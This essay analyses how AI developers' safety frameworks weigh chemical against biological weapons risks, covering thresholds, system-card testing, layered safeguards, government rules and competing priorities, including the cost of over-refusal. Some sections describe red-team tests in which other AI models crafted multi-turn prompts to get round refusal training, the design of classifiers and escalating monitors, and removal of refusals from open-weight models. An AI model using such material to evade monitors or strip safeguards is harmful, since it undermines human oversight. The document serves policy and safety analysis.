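| Anthropic, CB-2 | Chemical and biological, novel | Well-resourced teams | A judgement, with no test fixed in advance |
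| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | Early-warning tests, with expert assessment |
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Non-experts | In the trial, numerical limits applied to each kind of weapon separately |

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, also treated chemical and biological weapons as one domain.

Under the definition quoted in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

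In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the model High as a precaution and switched on the safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's report on the release, describes the High threshold as meaningful help for a novice to "create severe biological harm". This definition no longer mentions chemical harm. The omission may be shorthand, but it suggests that OpenAI had biological risk in mind when it made the decision.

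A joint category for chemical and biological weapons has a practical advantage for chemistry. Developers test models much less on chemistry than on biology, so a separate chemical threshold might go untriggered for lack of evidence. Under a joint threshold, worrying biology results trigger the chemical safeguards too. But a developer that looked mainly at biology results could underrate a model that was unusually good at chemistry and ordinary at biology.

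Amazon's framework also has a single threshold, but Gupta and colleagues reached a separate conclusion for each kind of weapon. An average across the four could have hidden the problem with radiological plans.

The companies also differ in how they treat uncertain results. The Amazon trial required proof of uplift, whereas OpenAI applied the High rating because it could not be sure the model fell short of the threshold. Given the same ambiguous trial, Amazon could reasonably report that its model had not crossed the threshold, while OpenAI could treat its model as if it had. Readers who compare the two announcements might wrongly conclude that OpenAI's model was more dangerous.

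### What counts as help

Uplift depends on the baseline, and three of the companies use a fixed one. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic judges help with novel weapons against a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a series of small improvements from going unreported.

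Google may still consider what other public models can do when it later decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a competitor's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

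These comparisons could matter more for chemistry, where a developer can easily argue that open-weight models and textbooks already help attackers a lot. That may often be true, but it is hard to check because there have been so few chemical trials.

### How much harm counts

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a known chemical or biological weapon. The weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic generally uses "catastrophic risks" to mean the most severe risks, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic gives no casualty figure for CB-1.

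The sarin attack on the Tokyo underground did not destabilise any global system, so on a literal reading, a model could help someone repeat it without crossing CB-1. Anthropic probably does not read its policy that literally, since it explicitly applies the threshold to chemical weapons. However, the wording does not specify how large a chemical attack would have to be to meet the threshold.

A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can do the job of a world-leading specialist in designing, testing and using a new weapon. Anthropic imagines a programme with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred of these specialists.

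A footnote limits CB-2 to weapons that could cause an event with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. A contagious organism could in principle do that, but even a new nerve agent designed with drug-discovery software almost certainly could not. The word "chemical" in this threshold therefore seems to have very little practical effect.

Neither threshold describes a group like Aum Shinrikyo very well. The cult had trained chemists and millions to spend, so it was more like the well-resourced team in CB-2 than the beginners in CB-1, but it made sarin, a known weapon.

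The gap may not matter much, because a model that can help a beginner will usually help a chemist too, and safeguards triggered by CB-1 apply to both. It would matter if a model gave experts a lot of help that beginners could not use, as a specialised chemistry system might. Google avoids part of the problem by defining the attacker by resources instead of training, so a lone professional chemist with little money would count.

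Google's main threshold is whether a model adds to "expected harm at severe scale", which depends on both the chance of an attack and its size. For example, if a successful plot would cause 100,000 casualties and a model raises its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the model adds 100 expected casualties. The model would have to raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points to add as many through a chemical attack that would hurt 200 people. A rule like this gives more weight to biological weapons when the agent is contagious. It can also count a small change in a very small chance, which the ten-point rule in the Amazon trial would miss.

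In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. It applies to the same four kinds of weapon, and Google gives no casualty figures for either level. Chemical attacks seem the most likely to fall into the lower level, since most recorded ones killed few people or none.

Google's process is lighter at the lower, tracked level. For its main thresholds, Google sets alert levels that a model would reach slightly earlier, recommends a security standard for the model's parameters and requires a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable. At the tracked level, it requires none of these but still tests the model, applies safeguards and assesses the remaining risk before release. This is a sensible way to address smaller threats, and the other frameworks in the table have no published equivalent for chemical and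 biological weapons.

### What the developers tested

OpenAI and Anthropic call their model reports system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. It had reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July, writing that it would "treat" that model as having CB-1 capabilities.

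The findings are hard to compare with older ones because Anthropic (2026) revised CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it was worried about. A model that fell below CB-2 in September was therefore judged by a different standard from one assessed at the start of the year.

For the September finding, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, the version it uses to measure the model's underlying ability. This avoids the doubt about refusals that the Amazon trial raised.

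The evidence still focused more on biological weapons than chemical ones. Anthropic labels the tests that people ran as biological and chemical, and the automated tests as biological only. The tests that people ran take up about two pages of the card, and the automated tests about eleven. Page counts are a crude measure, since two pages can hold an important trial, but the automated tests clearly concentrate on biological weapons even though the threshold's name includes both.

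Both automated tests for the CB-2 threat are biological. One involves modelling and designing RNA sequences, and the other the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Testing only biology makes sense if CB-2 in effect covers only weapons that could cause a pandemic. It is harder to justify for CB-1, where known chemical weapons are a realistic part of the threat.

Anthropic does not explain the difference in the card's summary. A shortage of chemistry questions can't fully explain it, because Anthropic has an automated test of organic chemistry. It reports the result in a separate chapter on the model's general abilities, where Mythos 5.1 leads on most of the life-science tests. An ordinary organic chemistry exam would be a poor measure of how much a model could help with a weapon, but the same is true of many of the biological tests that developers use as warnings.

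Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* had a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations, but it listed only biological results there. Anthropic has since started to name chemistry in its results.

OpenAI sometimes discusses chemical skill as a means to biological harm. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists predicting chemical reactions among the abilities that could help people with minimal expertise recreate biological threats. It adds that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. A model's progress in chemistry could therefore concern OpenAI even if the company was not considering chemical weapons.

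OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes a test of willingness in which other AI models wrote prompts designed to get round the model's training to refuse. OpenAI says the prompts covered biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. It doesn't list chemical weapons, and readers can't tell whether any of the violence prompts involved them. A separate figure for chemical weapons seems worth having, given the earlier finding that models refused far fewer requests about improvised chemical weapons than about explosives.

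OpenAI ran this test on Astra alone, without the classifiers and other protections it normally has. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognise a familiar style of attack. Another test was much more realistic than a single question, because attackers could read Astra's answers and adjust over several turns. Astra passed that test only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attempts.

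### Safeguards that follow from a threshold

Once a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain a set of protections that it calls ASL-3, or to improve on them. Anthropic described the planned design in October 2024, in four layers:

1. Access controls set the level of protection for each kind of user. Anthropic can relax them for a partner after checking how trustworthy the partner is and whether the work is beneficial.
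2. Classifiers read the user's request and the model's answer as the conversation happens, and can step in before the answer is complete.
3. Slower monitoring runs afterwards. A small, cheap model might scan large numbers of conversations and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model.
4. A response team looks for new ways of getting round the other layers, and updates the classifiers to block them.

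The layers complement each other because a real-time classifier has to work quickly, using only the conversation so far, while later monitoring can put more effort into fewer cases. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report flaws and protects the model's parameters against theft, since a thief could remove the other safeguards.

The 2024 plan covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the current policy applies the protections to both chemical and biological ones. But in the September card, Anthropic calls Fable 5.1's protections "biological safeguards", and gives biology and cybersecurity as its examples of areas where the model will not perform certain tasks. Outsiders therefore have more information about the biological protections than the chemical ones, though chemical requests may still be checked.

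Vetted access programmes also focus more on biology than on chemistry. Researchers who pass Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions in that field. In May 2026, OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a scheme for developers it trusts. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, the scheme is meant to help them build defences against biological threats and prepare for pandemics.

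These schemes make strict safeguards easier to accept, because a company can block more requests from the public if it gives vaccine researchers separate access. A chemist working on antidotes to nerve agents might well qualify as a life scientist. It is less clear that someone who studies industrial poisons, or trains factory staff to handle them, would qualify.

OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. In principle this suits chemistry, where the risk of a request depends heavily on who is making it.

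Google lists similar measures for all four kinds of weapon, including training the model to respond safely, monitoring, checks on users and action against accounts. It may also consider how often people have tried to misuse comparable models, and require stronger safeguards where attempts are common. This is one of the few provisions in these frameworks that could give chemical weapons higher priority because chemical plots, or questions about poisons, are more frequent.

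Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic would extend its protections to more kinds of use if a model crossed CB-2, and would share advice with policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It also recommends much tighter security across the industry at that point, but says it cannot commit to that standard on its own.

### What governments require

Some duties are now law. OpenAI published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). This document groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together, while OpenAI's own framework has a category for just chemical and biological risks.

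The California act has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. A chemical attack on the scale of Tokyo's would easily meet that threshold but fall far below the COVID-19 threshold in Anthropic's policy.

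Anthropic acknowledges the mismatch, saying that its policy uses "catastrophic" in the ordinary sense and that a separate compliance document covers the legal definitions. A company could therefore give chemical weapons little weight in its best-known policy and still be legally required to explain how it manages the risk from them. The act lets developers choose their tests, so a company could meet that requirement without running a trial on chemical weapons.

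American guidance on testing is voluntary. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, issued a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of AI models, which covers both chemical and biological weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, tests models by agreement with their developers. Its predecessor signed the first such agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The center lists biosecurity and chemical weapons as separate priorities. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release, treats chemistry and biology as a single area of work.

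The OPCW has no authority over AI companies. The chemical treaty binds governments, which must make it a crime for anyone under their jurisdiction to develop or use a chemical weapon. The OPCW has begun to study how AI affects the treaty and held a global conference on the subject in Morocco in October 2024. Biology has no equivalent of the OPCW, so a developer that wants outside help with biological risks has to rely on national institutes and private groups such as SecureBio.

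## Should safeguards focus on chemical weapons, biological weapons or something else?

AI developers' rules mostly set one threshold for both chemical and biological weapons, so each company still has to decide how to divide its testing and refusals between them. The four main answers are to put biology first, give chemistry at least equal weight, concentrate on ordinary violence, or rely more on controls over materials than on safeguards in the models. Their supporters disagree mainly about what holds attackers back.

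### Biology first

The case for focusing on biological weapons rests on the size of the worst attack. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), who works at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimated how much AI could add to the risk that an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model multiplies six estimates: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share could carry out the rest of the plan, what share would try in a given year, how often the result would become an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

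He then supposed that AI let an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan the attack. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the expected toll rose from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year.

A larger survey supports the same conclusion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, or 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even if such an epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that increase would amount to 950 expected deaths a year, close to the 965 deaths that Tin and colleagues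 counted in all chemical events over three decades.

The experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most thought no model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

Critics reply that little evidence supports these numbers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the research as nascent, often speculative and limited in its methods. Trials have improved since then, but Righetti's estimates still range from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year in his AI scenario. Six specialists reviewed his model, and their median estimate of the toll rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. They had read his reasoning first, so their estimates are not fully independent.

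His scenario also goes beyond anything a trial has found. In the Active Site laboratory trial, people with AI models did no better on the main outcome than people without them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of an outbreak after seeing that result. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold gain for novices, that likelihood would only double.

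Some popular accounts have also overstated the danger. In 2023 the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande took a dozen test tubes to a briefing beside the White House. According to Hersman and Nelson (2026), the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had given him the recipe. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, takes this as confirmation that anyone with an internet connection could conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction. The briefing doesn't confirm that, because Casagrande is a trained scientist and assembling the ingredients is the hard part.

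People who would prioritise biological weapons can concede most of this. If Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year were a hundred times too high, the increase would still be 120 deaths a year, about four times the yearly average in the chemical record. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a generally sceptical brief, also accepts that small chances of catastrophe "justify sustained vigilance". This is a good argument for prioritising contagious pathogens, but not for prioritising ricin or anthrax.

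### Equal or greater weight for chemistry

People who want safeguards to pay more attention to chemical weapons point to past attacks. All eleven mass-casualty attacks counted by Gupta and colleagues were chemical, yet most AI testing focuses on biological risks. Tech Policy Press calls the pandemic threat legitimate but argues that it has drawn attention away from more accessible chemical, explosive and radiological attacks.

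Biology tests can't substitute for chemistry tests, because making a chemical weapon involves different steps from making a virus. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article, says an OPCW report has acknowledged that bundling the two fields together has a drawback. A first serious trial with chemists would probably change developers' beliefs more than another biology trial would, even if chemical weapons are the smaller danger.

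The chemical weapons that groups have used most need the least explanation, which weakens the case for focusing safeguards on them. If an attacker already knows enough, a chatbot's help adds little, so refusing it prevents little. In the only controlled trial that covers chemistry, Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for chemical plans, which fits this view.

The best reply is that some groups have wanted a better weapon than they could make. Miotto, writing for the European Leadership Network, counts at least 76 chemical attacks by the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. Few of its members had the training to make anything better than low-grade mustard agent. Expert advice might greatly help a group that has money, premises and materials but hardly any chemists. Nobody has published a trial with participants who resemble such a group.

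Jogalekar adds that knowledge and access to materials are harder to separate than people assume, because control lists don't keep up with changes in chemistry. Members of the chemical weapons treaty took 27 months to list the Novichok nerve agents after their first use. He thinks even a few more successful attacks could do serious political damage and lead some governments to suspend civil liberties, though he doesn't predict a wave of basement laboratories.

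These arguments strongly support testing AI models properly on chemistry. The case for having models refuse more chemistry questions is weaker, because nobody yet knows which answers would help an attacker.

### Ordinary violence first

Terrorists mostly use simple weapons. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS. Peter Bergen's list of simple attacks in CTC Sentinel (2026) includes one on New Year's Day 2025, when a man with a truck killed 14 people in New Orleans. Aum's attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13, by the Japanese ministry's count.

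Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, in an earlier issue of CTC Sentinel, explain the pattern by attackers' preference for technology that is cheap, reliable, easy to get and easy to adapt. Planning for hypothetical catastrophes therefore uses money and attention that could go towards attacks that actually happen. It can also lead governments into bad decisions. Fear that terrorists would get weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Barack Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, but researchers still can't confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and terrorists were meanwhile turning to knives and vehicles.

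People who hold this position make two different recommendations. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that chatbots change much, so their argument favours ordinary counterterrorism over new safeguards on models. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism, replying in the July issue of CTC Sentinel (2026), agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because a model with its refusals removed, running on a private computer, is itself cheap, simple and hard to detect. He wants developers to test terrorist misuse as a separate category. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, similarly finds that companies and governments cover such misuse inconsistently.

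But simple attacks are also where a model helps least. Driving a truck into a crowd doesn't require a chatbot, and the models in Hadley's pilot already refused most requests about explosives. Past attacks may also be a poor guide to future ones. Bergen discusses exaggerated fears at length but ends with the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable.

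Hadley answers that a model is more likely to help in small amounts over a long conversation than through the one decisive recipe critics imagine. It can correct a mistake, settle a doubt or treat the project as serious. In his pilot study, models complied with about two-thirds of requests on matters such as operational security and planning by AI agents. If he is right, developers should worry less about bomb recipes, which they already guard fairly well, and more about the planning around them.

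There is some evidence that attackers have used chatbots to learn about explosives. CSIS cites a report that Indian investigators accuse the main suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi of learning about explosive devices from YouTube and ChatGPT. Because the suspect allegedly used both, it is hard to tell what ChatGPT added.

### Controls on materials first

An AI model's refusal affects only the people who use that model, while a check on who buys synthetic DNA or a restricted chemical applies to every buyer, including one who learned everything from textbooks. Such a check also doesn't stop a student from asking a question. If attackers are limited mainly by materials and practical skill, it makes sense to put most of the effort there.

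Jogalekar is worried about AI, but he supplies some of the best evidence for this view. He attributes the lack of publicly documented amateur attempts to make nerve agents to the policing of their precursors, not to a shortage of chemical knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley's account of the Soviet anthrax programme supports the claim about skill. *Building Barricades* (2026), which tested how far AI agents could help to plan the production of toxins, recommends extending DNA screening and chemical suppliers' checks to more of what such production requires. It also recommends better safeguards on models, so it does not treat physical controls as a substitute for them.

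The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a similar combination. With screening of DNA orders, closed models and better protection against attempts to get round refusals, their median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, removing about nine-tenths of the increase from AI. The combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came from physical controls.

These controls have gaps for industrial chemicals and insiders, and nobody controls skill. A government can restrict a chemical by adding it to a list, but it can't make laboratory work harder to learn. If Brent and McKelvey are even partly right about what models can already teach, the skill barrier could weaken without anyone intending it.

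Chatbots may also make plots harder for police to detect. In a 2017 plot in Australia, the Islamic State sent instructions to operatives online. Miotto points out that such communication can expose a plot, but someone who gets instructions from a chatbot does not need to communicate with a group.

Defenders of physical controls can answer that an attack has to succeed at every stage. If AI doubles an attacker's chance of having the skill, a control that halves the chance of getting the material cancels out the increase. This argument holds only where the control is hard to avoid, so it is most convincing for dangerous pathogens and nerve agents, and least convincing for a poison on general sale.

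### Why accessibility doesn't settle the matter

Safeguards on an AI model withhold knowledge, so they prevent an attack only if the attacker lacks that knowledge, can't easily get it elsewhere and could overcome the remaining barriers with it. AI may add little for attackers seeking a weapon that is easy to obtain, because they already know enough. It may help them a lot with a harder weapon, or that weapon may stay out of reach because they still lack the materials or skill.

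The Amazon trial, for example, found only 42 radiological plots in the historical record, compared with 387 chemical ones, but the model materially improved only the radiological plans. A developer that ranked the weapons by how often groups had tried them would have examined radiological weapons last.

Suppose that, for the invented plots from earlier, AI raises the chance of success by one percentage point for a chemical plot and by a tenth of a point for a biological one. The table adds ordinary attacks and the number of plots of each type, keeping roughly the recorded ratio of four chemical plots to each biological one. The two biological columns show the same two plots under different assumptions.

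| Invented figures for one year | Chemical | Contagious biological | Biological, capped | Ordinary violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without AI | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance of success with AI | 4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31% |
| Casualties if it succeeds | 200 | 100,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Casualties added by AI, per plot | 2 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Number of plots | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
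| Casualties added by AI, per year | 16 | 200 | 0.4 | 100 |

Per plot, AI adds fifty times as much expected harm through a contagious weapon as through a chemical one. If the biological attack can hurt no more than 200 people, AI instead adds ten times as much through the chemical weapon. Chemical plots are four times as common as biological ones, but this doesn't change the order in either comparison. AI adds the least expected harm per plot through ordinary violence, but these attacks are so common that ordinary violence ranks second over a year.

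The choice between chemistry and biology therefore depends mostly on what share of biological plots involve a contagious pathogen. If the share is one in ten, AI adds about 20 biological casualties a year, close to the 16 it adds from chemistry. If it is below about one in thirteen, AI adds more casualties from chemistry. Contagious pathogens make up a small part of the recorded biological cases, so the real share could easily be above or below that threshold.

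The other important input is whether AI changes the chance of success at all. If both biological plots involve a contagious organism, biological weapons are the higher priority as long as AI adds more than 0.008 percentage points to each plot's chance of success. No trial could detect an effect that small. But if AI adds nothing, refusals prevent no harm, regardless of how deadly the weapon is.

Righetti's model shows why an increase in either the ability or the willingness to attack may not be enough by itself to cause the highest death tolls. Raising only the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus, to 10 per cent, kept the expected toll below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only the share who would try, to one in a million, kept it below 33,000. Raising both pushed it above 100,000. An AI model that makes such an attack easier would be much more dangerous if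 it also persuaded more people that the attack was worth trying.

### The price of refusing legitimate users

Refusing a question can also harm people who needed the answer. Suppose strict safeguards stop half of the harm that AI adds, but block a million legitimate chemistry questions a year and only 100,000 legitimate biology questions, because far fewer people ask about dangerous pathogens.

| Invented safeguard | Casualties prevented | Legitimate questions refused | Refused per casualty prevented |
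|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, contagious biology | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Strict, all chemistry | 8 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 |
| Narrow, chemical weapons only | 6 | 20,000 | about 3,300 |

Now suppose that one refused question in 50,000 leads to an injury that an answer would have prevented, perhaps because a parent could not find out how to deal with a spilled cleaning product. The biological safeguard causes 2 injuries and prevents 100 casualties. The strict chemical safeguard causes 20 injuries and prevents 8 casualties, so it does more harm than good. The narrow chemical safeguard, which refuses requests about making or using a weapon but answers questions about safe handling and first aid, causes fewer than one injury and prevents 6 casualties.

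Nobody has measured how much harm refusals cause, and most refused users lose only time. If refusals caused one injury per million, even the strict chemical safeguard would prevent more harm than it caused. But the conclusion for chemistry depends on this rate, while for contagious biology almost any plausible rate gives the same result. Giving chemistry more weight should therefore mean better tests and more precise refusals, not simply more refusals.

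### What each answer means in practice

The table shows what a developer would do if it fully accepted one of the answers.

| Priority | Testing budget | Refusals | Vetted access | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mostly laboratory trials relevant to contagious pathogens | Strict on a small part of virology | Essential for the researchers this blocks | Withhold a model that could help to cause a pandemic |
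| Chemistry | New trials with novices and trained chemists | Precise, with safety advice left open | Extended to poison and industrial safety specialists | Test chemical capability separately first |
| Ordinary violence | Long conversations graded by terrorism specialists | Based on signs of intent more than on subject | Little use, because the subjects are too common | Test how easily users can remove refusals |
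| Controls on materials | Whether a model makes the controls less effective | Lighter where suppliers' checks are strong | Mainly for buyers of materials, not users of models | More acceptable if the controls work |

Vetted access, which Righetti calls structured access, suits biology best because there are fewer legitimate users to check. In chemistry, verifying employers, such as hospitals and chemical plants, might be more practical than verifying individuals.

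People disagree most about open-weight models, because publishing one is irreversible. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the parameters of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, four days after British and American government testers reported on its cyber abilities. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But the testers examined the version that Moonshot ran itself, with its safety training intact. Hadley says nobody outside the company can know how the model will behave once somebody tries to remove that training.

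He would expect developers to try this on their own models before release and publish the result. If the refusals can be removed and the model is very capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release. Someone who puts biology first would see that as close to a minimum. For someone who trusts physical controls, the model's answers matter less if the user can't buy the material, but that person should still want those controls in place before the model is released.

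The strong open-weight models also weaken the optimistic forecast about safeguards, because the experts assumed that governments would require the leading models to stay closed. Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have less to recover. Righetti lists this among the measures already available. It is probably easier in virology, where the most dangerous material is fairly specialised, than in chemistry, where much of it overlaps with ordinary industrial knowledge.

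### Choices that suit all four answers

Some safeguards make sense whether the focus is on chemical weapons, biological weapons or something else. The one with the least downside is refusing to help people who openly say they want to hurt someone, since hardly any legitimate user would notice. The models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot still complied with some of these requests.

Developers could also report their results separately for contagious pathogens, toxins and other non-contagious agents, industrial chemicals, nerve agents and explosives, because readers can't use a single "ChemBio" figure to compare these priorities. Each category needs separate scores for capability and willingness.

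A small chemistry trial would also be worth running. People who would put biology first would learn whether they are neglecting a chemical risk, and sceptics would get evidence for their view if the model made no difference. The trial should include people with some training, since an average novice may be unable to use good advice.

All four groups have reason to support screening of DNA orders and checks by chemical suppliers, which still work after an open-weight model is released. Pre-release tests of how easily users can remove a model's refusals are also useful to all four, because the first three groups' proposals rely on those refusals and the fourth group needs to know when they will fail.

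Companies now do most of this testing on their own models. CSIS recommends that an independent body test and audit the safeguards for both chemical and biological weapons, and work with companies to improve the safeguards instead of penalising the companies. GNET proposes a dedicated channel for intelligence about how terrorists use AI, along with exercises whose results companies and governments share. A company could then learn through the channel that attackers had changed methods before it saw the change in its own users' conversations, and shift its testing budget to match.
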